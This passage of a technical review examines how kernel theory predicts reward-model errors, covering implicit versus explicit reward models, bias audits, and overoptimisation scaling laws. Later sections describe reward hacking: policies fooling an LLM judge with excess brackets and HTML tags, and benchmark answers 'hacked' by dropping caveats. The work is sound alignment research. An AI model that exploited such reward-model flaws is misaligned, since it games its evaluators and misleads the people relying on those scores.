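Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2022) tested this on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained on 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each test with five random training sets. In most experiments they turned the task into filling in a blank. For example, to classify a film review, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

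Three criteria were used to test whether fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression. Kernel regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel had to achieve at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, a linear approximation in the parameters had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to change little during training. Kernel regression consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks met all three criteria.

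Sentiment tasks fitted the kernel account best. With 64 examples per class, kernel regression scored 89.2% on the sentiment task SST-2 and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On TREC, which involves classifying questions by type, kernel regression scored 77.8% and fine-tuning 93.2%. On SNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 65.5% and 77.3%. Two other inference tasks, MNLI and QNLI, also failed to show kernel behaviour, as did MPQA, which involves classifying short phrases by polarity. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused these failures. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and the word "Maybe" made some of the inference examples ungrammatical.

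A reward model is a less favourable case than most of these tasks. Malladi and colleagues' theorem requires the pretrained model's initial error on the task to vanish as its width grows, and they point out that a model with a new, random readout cannot meet this condition. Consistent with this, when they replaced the prompt with a new classification layer, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points with a prompt. This happened even though they had trained the new layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole model.

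The optimiser changes the kernel too. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, which early in training moves each parameter by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. The matching kernel is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)), where sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. This kernel isn't symmetric, so the theory of eigenfunctions and learning curves doesn't apply to it directly. Later in training, Adam's updates may not correspond to any kernel.

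Later work has mostly used or enforced the linear approximation. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) saves compute by using kernel regression instead of fine-tuning to estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks for laziness in LLaMA-3-8B, a much larger model than RoBERTa, but states its theory only for the kernel of the output layer. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters and proves that this penalty limits the gap between the network and its linear approximation.

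In the RoBERTa experiments, a strong penalty brought the fine-tuned network closer to its linear approximation. On SST-2, the distance between their outputs fell from 2.79 without a penalty to 1.71 with the strongest one, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weaker penalties gave the best accuracy, 93.0%, but left the network further from its linear approximation than no penalty did. A developer can therefore make fine-tuning more linear, sometimes with lower accuracy, but can't assume it will be linear. All these tests used ordinary test data, so they provide little evidence about whether the kernel would predict a fine-tuned model's errors on unfamiliar inputs.

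### Two kinds of reward model and their kernels

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, come closer to testing the off-data claim. They compared two kinds of reward model that can share the same language model, comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss. An explicit reward model uses the linear readout described above, r(a) = u·h(a). An implicit reward model takes its score from the probability that the language model gives to the answer:

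r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training and β is a fixed coefficient. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, trains an implicit reward model of this kind.

Suppose training takes one small step, with learning rate η, on a comparison that a⁺ won and a⁻ lost. By the same reasoning as for gradient flow on comparisons, the score of any other answer b then changes, to first order, by

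Δr(b) = ηg [K(b, a⁺) − K(b, a⁻)],

where g is the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong choice and K is the current tangent kernel. An unseen answer's score rises if the answer is more similar to the winner than to the loser.

To calculate K, Razin and colleagues assume that training leaves the hidden representations fixed and changes only the final layer. For the explicit model, K is then h(b)·h(a). The final layer of the implicit model turns the hidden representation before each token into probabilities for that token, and the kernel becomes

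K(b, a) = β² Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ hₖ(b)·hₗ(a).

Here hₖ(b) is the hidden representation just before token k of answer b. If pₖ(v) is the probability of token v at that point, and qₗ(v) the probability of v at position l of answer a, the coefficient is

ρₖₗ = [1 if bₖ = aₗ, otherwise 0] − qₗ(bₖ) − pₖ(aₗ) + Σᵥ pₖ(v)qₗ(v).

The coefficient ρ depends on whether the tokens are identical, and it can be negative. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 each to "yes" and "certainly" as a one-word answer. Then ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 between "yes" and itself, and −0.5 between "certainly" and "yes". A step that rewards "yes" therefore lowers the score of "certainly", even though the two words mean the same here and the model has the same hidden representation before each. In the explicit model, the score of "certainly" rises if its representation is closer to that of "yes" than to that of the losing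 answer.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-word answers, an implicit model with fixed representations never learns to rank two words that did not appear in training. Each comparison changes only the final-layer weights for the two words compared. The scores of two unseen words therefore shift by the same amount, so they stay tied and accuracy remains at 50%. In kernel terms, the similarity between the unseen pair and every training pair is exactly zero, so more comparisons of other words do not help. The explicit model can learn to rank unseen words because its readout approaches the direction that separates the representations of preferred and rejected words by the widest margin. It eventually ranks an unseen pair correctly whenever that direction does.

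### Accuracy on paraphrases and new subjects

In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 80 statements. The preferred answers agreed with the statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of model learned these comparisons perfectly. The researchers then reworded the answers, for example as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". Explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. Implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, which means they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed with the statement.

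The initial kernel predicted the explicit models' success. Razin and colleagues calculated the widest-margin direction from the hidden representations before training. This direction correctly ranked all the reworded pairs for language models already trained to follow instructions, and about 97% of them for the others. Training could change every parameter of the reward models, but their behaviour was still consistent with the calculation, which kept the representations fixed. However, the test was easy because it used only a few short answers with opposite meanings.

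They also trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons from a general chat dataset or 1,000 from a maths dataset. The table gives average accuracy over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | The same answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
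| Chat | The same answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | New maths comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat comparisons | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Maths | Code (RewardBench) | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Both kinds of model classified more than 99% of their training comparisons correctly, so training accuracy did not predict these differences. The differences were clearest in maths, where the two kinds did equally well on new examples from the same dataset, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to chance on a differently worded benchmark.

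The chat results are more ambiguous. Razin and colleagues describe explicit models as more robust to changes of wording, and these models were more accurate than implicit ones on the reworded answers. But they were already more accurate on the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each kind by between 6 and 7 points, and translation into French lowered it by 11 points for the explicit models and only 3 for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues attribute the explicit models' advantage on the original wording to robustness to wording as well, since new chat answers also differ in wording from the training answers.

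Razin and colleagues' theory does not explain their results on new subjects. After training on chat, implicit reward models did much better than explicit ones on one of the maths benchmarks and on code. They suggest that other factors must be involved and leave these to future research.

### The explanations that failed

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This counts against a popular explanation for implicit models' lower accuracy, which is that they must learn to do both and that writing is harder. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that initially writes a correct answer once in a million attempts could learn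 to score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer fewer than three times in a million.

They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the goal is to find a route that visits each of ten points in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find in general. On new puzzles, implicit models correctly distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a valid route themselves. Explicit models distinguished them correctly 98.0% of the time.

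Two other differences between the designs did not explain the gap either. An implicit model uses the hidden representation at every token, whereas an explicit model normally uses only the last token's. The gap remained when the researchers gave explicit models the average representation over the whole answer, and when they removed π_ref from the implicit score. They ran both checks on a single language model with 8 billion parameters.

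This is the closest test so far of a kernel-style prediction for reward models. The two designs used the same data and base model and fitted the training comparisons equally well, but their kernels differed. That difference correctly predicted which design would handle reworded answers better in the controlled test and in maths. It did not predict how large the errors would be. The prediction was based on the similarity between particular answers, not on a general preference for low frequencies.

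### Keeping the pretrained representation

If behaviour on unfamiliar answers depends on the hidden representation, changing that representation less during training might help. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from the concern that a random readout can distort pretrained features early in training. They kept the language model's original output layer alongside the new readout, and trained the shared representation on both tasks at once:

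total loss = (1 − α) × comparison loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest version, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. The researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons. They tested it on held-out comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human preferences between chatbot answers).

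| Reward model | Comparisons | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen representation | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Frozen representation | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

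The models with a frozen representation are the closest to kernel regression with a fixed kernel, although their nonlinear readout could learn some features. They had the lowest accuracy on every test, and ten times as much data did not improve their score on the original collection. The pretrained representation alone apparently lacked something the comparisons required.

With 400,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning improved on the frozen representation by 8.3 points on the original collection, but by only 1.7 on MT-Bench, where the data were unfamiliar. Adding the text-generation loss helped more on unfamiliar data, with a gain of 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 1.1 on the original collection. The best results therefore came from a representation that could adapt but still had to support text generation.

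These numbers are good evidence that the extra loss helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by preserving the representation. The loss also gives the model more training on the preferred answers, which might help even if the representation were not preserved. An ensemble of three ordinary reward models also improved on a single one, scoring 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench after training on 400,000 comparisons.

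The length (norm) of the hidden representation vector matters as well as its direction. In the explicit model's update, doubling the norm of h(b) doubles the change in the score of b, so an answer with an unusually large norm can receive an extreme score without resembling the winners any more closely. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed limiting how widely these norms vary. If two answers have vectors with norms of 10 and 30 in the same direction, equalising the norms removes a threefold difference in score. This cannot correct a readout that points in the wrong direction, so a reward model that had learned to favour long answers over good ones would still give a long, bad answer too high a score, though a less extreme one.

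Another approach is to make the model treat particular answers as similar. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on altered inputs and finds that penalising them for scoring paraphrases differently makes them more robust. The benefit extended to an alteration quite unlike paraphrasing, but not to the benchmark's safety questions, probably because the training data contained no examples explicitly about safety.

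### When shortcuts appear

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tracked shortcuts while a reward model was training. It edited the preferred answer in each comparison to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases, while keeping the content. If the edit greatly changed the answer's lead over the rejected one, or reversed their order, the model was relying on those features, and the comparison was given less weight in training. In the simplest case, where the order doesn't reverse, an edit that reduces the lead from 1.5 to 1.1 gives a sensitivity of 0.4 and lowers the weight from 1 to 0.6.

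They tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard section contains comparisons where surface features are a poor guide to quality. A reward model with 4 billion parameters scored 41.3% on this section after ordinary training and 50.0% with the new weights. Its score on the easy section hardly changed (91.3% and 91.1%). The improvement is substantial, but random guessing would also score 50%, so the method removed a harmful preference without teaching the model to judge the hard cases. A model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the hard section.

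The timing of the measurement made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the smaller model's score on the hard section fell to 38.5%, below the score from ordinary training. Measuring once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and the score rose steadily with more frequent measurement. They conclude that models come to rely on shortcuts during training, so early measurements identify the wrong comparisons.

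That result is consistent with a fixed kernel. A reward model with a new readout gives almost arbitrary scores before training, so an edit's initial effect on those scores is little help in predicting what the model will learn. The same would be true of a perfectly lazy network, whose scores change during training even though its kernel does not. A prediction based on the kernel would instead use the initial similarities between the edited answers and the training answers to estimate how sensitive the trained model will be to the edit, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

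### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied how a reward model's behaviour on a comparison changes when that comparison is left out of its training data. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other 5. They measured how much the model had to memorise a comparison by the difference in the average probability of the correct choice between training with it and training without it.

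Reward models could rank an unseen comparison well if the preferred answer was longer or more complex, or if only the preferred answer complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the comparisons that required the most memorisation had brief preferred answers, some of them a single word. Preferences for refusals were also hard to predict unless the model had seen the comparison in training. The models therefore relied on length and compliance to rank unfamiliar comparisons.

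Kernel regression could produce this pattern if length had a large eigenvalue and therefore governed predictions for unseen answers, while narrow bumps in the learned function fitted the exceptions. But Verhoeven and colleagues did not measure eigenvalues or the order in which the models learned these features, so their results are compatible with the kernel account but do not test it.

The reward models also memorised peculiarities of each dataset. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of some of them. When an answer from a usually preferred language model lost a comparison, the reward model had to memorise the result. In Community, where all the answers to a prompt came from the same language model, memorisation was unusually high for people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.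 Learning such patterns would improve a reward model's score on a test set drawn from the same dataset, so the test would not reveal the problem.

The third finding, which was less expected, was that the models memorised comparisons in which people had a strong preference more than those in which the answers were close. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, because a good reward model should infer the obvious cases from general rules. The training loss for PRISM used the strength of each preference, which could explain part of the effect, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss did not use it.

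The estimates for individual comparisons are noisy because only five models were trained without each one. The evidence for each feature's role is also correlational, and a set of labelled features explained between 33% and 39% of the variation in memorisation.

### The missing spectrum

No published study appears to have computed the kernel spectrum of a reward model and used it to predict that model's errors on shifted data. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues came closest, computing the tangent kernel of RoBERTa on 32 training examples for each of four classification tasks. They summarised its spectrum by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, after adding a small ridge to both. For a fixed choice of trainable parameters, tasks with a higher ratio tended to have lower accuracy.

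There are only four tasks, and they differ in many ways besides their spectra. When the researchers changed which layers they trained on a set of film reviews, the ratio rose from 179 to 5,899, but accuracy fell only from 89.56% to 89.50%. A summary of the eigenvalues also leaves out how much of the target lies in each component, which separated the easy digit tasks from the hard ones in Canatar and colleagues' experiments. The test data also came from the same distribution as the training data.

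Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Lavie and Ringel point out that finding a kernel's exact eigenfunctions on rich data is intractable, even for someone who knows the true distribution and the target. Estimating them from a sample is much easier, at least for a linear readout on a frozen representation. The eigenvalues are then those of a covariance matrix with a few thousand rows, calculated from the differences between answers' hidden representations. A second sample of answers, from the shifted distribution, would provide the overlap matrix.

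Such a calculation would take little compute, but the frozen models in Yang, Ding and colleagues' experiments were the least accurate. A test useful to developers would also have to include fine-tuned models. Researchers could compute the tangent kernel before and after fine-tuning and check whether either version predicts which out-of-distribution comparisons the fine-tuned reward model gets wrong.

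## Errors found in trained reward models and what optimisation does with them

An audit tests a trained reward model, usually by changing one property of an answer and recording how the score changes. If the model has learned mostly simple functions, its errors should depend on a few easily detected properties, such as length, and should be similar across prompts.

### Biases that a linear edit removes

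Fein and colleagues audited five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they took school maths questions and paired an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words, with a correct one averaging 171. They then replaced the correct answer with a padded version of about 477 words. A model without length bias would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded.

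The test for overconfidence was to add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and measure how much the reward model's accuracy dropped. The test for sycophancy was to take questions the reward model could answer correctly, have the user suggest a wrong answer, and count how often the model then preferred it.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise answer | Accuracy, padded answer | Padded, after edit | Points lost to hedging | Lost after edit | Agrees with wrong suggestion |
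|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 | 31% |

The older model favoured long answers, while the four newer ones penalised them. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. A bias towards simple functions could explain why a model relies on length, but whether the model favours or penalises long answers depends on the data.

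Accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions also varied with the position of the correct option, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 for the others. To study style, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers and measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to them, relative to the other nine. The correlations between this relative probability and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models tended to score answers higher when Qwen2.5-7B gave them a relatively high probability, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

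The edit in the table works on the hidden representation h. For length, the researchers averaged the representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a vector p of length 1. They then replaced h with

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If u is the readout, the score changes from u·h to u·h − (u·p)(p·h). This change removed nearly all of the hedging penalty, and most of the length effect in every model except Skywork-Llama-8B. It also reduced the effect of answer order in some models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell by less than one point. The length direction came only from maths answers, but removing it cut the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07.

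The same method did not work for sycophancy. On one benchmark, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also reduced acceptance of correct suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues expect a single linear edit to fail for style too, because style is entangled with content.

### Why linear does not mean low-frequency

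If removing one direction removes a bias, the bias is close to a single linear term in the score, with the same coefficient for every prompt. Such a term is simple in the ordinary sense, and a model that had learned to use length or confidence as a shortcut would have one.

A linear term counts as low-frequency in the kernel's sense only if p·h varies a lot across the training comparisons. In the two-feature example, x₂ was linear but did not count because it hardly varied. Fein and colleagues did not measure this variation on the training data, and it is larger in their test answers, where the padded versions are almost three times as long as the concise ones. Earlier layers of the network may also compute p·h from the text in a very complicated way.

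Linearity in the last layer is also partly guaranteed, because the score is u·h. Removing the direction of u would eliminate every bias along with every useful preference. The researchers found a direction that encoded length or hedging and little else, which is the informative result.

A bias can be simple even when a linear edit fails. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. Most did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement are represented similarly. Agreement with the user could therefore be as simple a feature as length, but it would be harder to remove safely because users are often right.

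### Different scores for equally good answers

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models give correct answers very different scores. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won no title there that year, got −18.8, so a wrong answer scored higher than a correct one. A model that had learned a simple rule for correctness might give all correct answers about the same score.

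They measure this with two probabilities, both of which allow a tolerance ε:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when answer a is better than b.
- Specificity is the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by at most ε when the answers are equally good.

The paper calls a model with low specificity oversensitive, and proves that a model can be oversensitive even if it always ranks a better answer above a worse one. Suppose answers are either good or bad, the average scores of the two groups are s apart, and each score has an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. No bad answer can then outscore a good one. With a tolerance of ε, in units of s, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). At zero tolerance these are 1 and 0. Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε = 2/3. Rounding every score to 0 or 1, with the threshold halfway between the two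 groups, raises both measures to 1.

The theorem shows that a good threshold exists but not how to find it, and Farah's score violates the theorem's assumption that errors never reverse a ranking. In practice, the researchers use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate how uncertain each score is. They run the reward model four times on the same answer, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, and take the standard deviation of the four scores. They then group answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount Δ and replace each score with the rank of its group.

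For the Skywork models, Δ is 10 and the required probability is 0.8. The researchers chose these values using 13 handwritten prompts. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 3, the probability is about 0.83 when they differ by 6, so the answers can share a group, and 0.68 when they differ by 8, so they can't.

The audit tested four reward models on a part of RewardBench 2 whose prompts can have several correct answers. For each prompt, the tolerance was a tenth of the spread of scores.

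| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

All four models distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well, but they gave clearly different scores to the two answers in more than half of the equally good pairs. Grouping improved specificity but reduced discriminative ability, substantially so for GRM.

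Viswanathan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against each reward model, using either raw or grouped scores. With two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks, this gave 24 comparisons between raw and grouped scores. Grouping helped by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and made no clear difference in the other 14. On the MATH benchmark, the language model solved 47.2% of problems before this training. Training on ArmoRM's raw scores reduced that to 19.1% with the weaker penalty and 20.8% with the stronger one. With grouped scores, it fell less, to 38.0% and 45.1%.

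### Where the extra sensitivity comes from

Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the unwanted variation, which the theorem treats as random, is a fixed function of the answer, so a policy can learn to exploit it.

One possible source is overfitting to mistakes in the comparisons. Models trained on different comparisons should then rank correct answers differently. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM rank them similarly. Both score Djokovic above Barbora Strýcová, Strýcová above her doubles partner Hsieh Su-wei, and all three above the men's doubles champions. This is only one prompt, but it suggests a shared cause, such as how well known each player is.

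A preference for famous names could be left over from pretraining. The hidden representations of "Djokovic" and "Farah" presumably differ in many ways unrelated to who won a title. Training would push the weights on those differences to zero only if the comparisons contained evidence that the differences don't matter, and a dataset that records a winner for every pair contains little such evidence. The shared preference for text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability could have a similar origin. People may also have preferred the famous names, in which case the model has learned a real pattern in its data.

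A bias towards smooth functions could also contribute to oversensitivity. Scoring every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer 0 requires a sudden step, which contains high frequencies. A learner biased towards low frequencies would replace the step with a gradual slope, so correct answers at different points on the slope would get different scores. Grouping the scores restores the step. Oversensitivity therefore looks like a counterexample to simplicity bias if "simple" means having few distinct values, but not if it means varying smoothly across the representation.

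The dropout measurements can't show which explanation is right. Developers usually train reward models without dropout, so the spread of scores is only a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. Taking more dropout samples did not improve the results.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

An audit finds errors on answers the auditor chose, but optimisation moves the policy towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly. If the kernel account is right, these will probably be answers for which the training comparisons provide little information, so their scores depend mostly on the prior.

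Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward during such a search. They let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

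d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and are unrelated to the KL penalty. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

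Larger reward models had smaller β, and more comparisons also led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it acted much like early stopping.

Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the true reward. Each extra point of learned score then adds half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward rises more slowly but keeps rising. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the training distribution, where, for example, a model may have learned that longer answers are always better. They infer this by elimination, and noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

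Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the original policy. The training comparisons came from the same policy, so even extreme selection picked only answers that could have appeared in training. The fall in the gold score is therefore evidence about rare answers, not answers outside the training distribution. The kernel formulas have more support for rare answers.

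*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for policies trained on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller policies extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length, as a simplicity bias would suggest. But correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only cause.

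A policy can also reach answers that the comparisons say nothing about without losing true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a model in which every answer has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ. An answer that never appears in the comparisons keeps its prior mean, as it would under a kernel that gives different answers zero similarity. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

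σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. The model's unseen answers are average, so choosing them brings no gain but does no harm compared with the starting policy. For the true reward to fall below its starting level, the learned reward has to overrate answers that are worse than average.

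Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for √M. The test prompts were all new, so any gain had to come from generalisation between answers, which the theory represents only through p. The close fit is therefore weak evidence for the assumption that unseen answers keep the prior mean.

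### Sharp peaks and flat errors

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that policies often exploit narrow peaks in the learned reward. They assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between answers. Two answers a distance δ apart can then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the learned reward separates them by K, and K is larger than Lδ, it must be wrong about the pair. The excess Bradley–Terry loss is at least

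2[g(K) − g(Lδ)]² × (the probability that the policy produces such a pair),

where g is the logistic function. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and such pairs making up a tenth of the policy's output, the excess loss is at least 0.013. They also show that these pairs are rare if small changes to the policy's parameters hardly lower the learned reward. That proof requires a smooth learned reward and continuous actions, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

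Their method adds a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards flat regions. In a related experiment on summarising posts, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers all fell together. On a set of general instructions, a policy with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

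The contrast was larger when a prompted language model judged maths answers. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 1.9% after training without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. Policies trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and HTML tags.

These results suggest that many exploited errors were sharp, which a strong preference for smooth functions would not produce. They also suggest that a policy can move far from its starting point and remain where the learned reward is accurate, so distance alone doesn't determine the risk. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour regions where the learned reward is flat and wrong. A smooth prior can create such regions, as the Gaussian kernel did in the task that deducted a point for every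 step.

### Staying close to the data

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained to stay closer to their reference model suffered more damage when later optimised against learned rewards. If distance from the training data were the only danger, staying close should have made them safer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on general chat comparisons at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels holding it closer to its reference model. They then optimised each version on maths questions against the average of three learned reward models, and compared the learned reward with actual accuracy. Their measure of cumulative damage was 31.1 at the lowest level, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

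The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The damage measure counts only the times when the learned reward, relative to its starting value, was higher than accuracy, and for most of training it was lower. The penalty in the second stage also grew with the level of conservatism, so the versions differed in more than their starting points. The proposed mechanism, that conservative training makes the policy less varied, has little support. The policies' entropies were almost identical (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with conservatism.

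The more conservative policies produced answers slightly closer to the centre of the reward models' training data (a cosine distance of 0.163, compared with 0.175), but the three reward models' scores for these answers varied more (an average standard deviation of 2.09, compared with 1.80). Distance from the centre is a poor measure of how much information the training data provide about an answer, because there can be no data near the centre, as in the middle of the circle in the test of random network distillation.

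### Errors in ordinary-looking answers

A policy may not have to change its answers much to find errors. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one that has a single targeted flaw. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote them into hacked versions, keeping their structure and making them only 1% longer on average. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

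Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of all test pairs, but some failed badly on particular flaws. When the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the good answer only 21.4% of the time and FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B only 40.0%. Fein and colleagues found the same preference for confident answers in other models, so it is probably widespread.

Liu, Bo and colleagues then edited the readout. For each model, they took the three or four professional flaws it handled worst, computed the average shift in hidden representation from good to hacked answers for each flaw, and reduced the readout's weight on all these directions at once. This raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 points and had little effect on the others. These errors therefore involve several directions, and differences in length can't explain the professional ones. In every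 model, the best edit reversed the sign of the weights on these directions, so part of the improvement came from a new preference against the flaws rather than from removing a shortcut.

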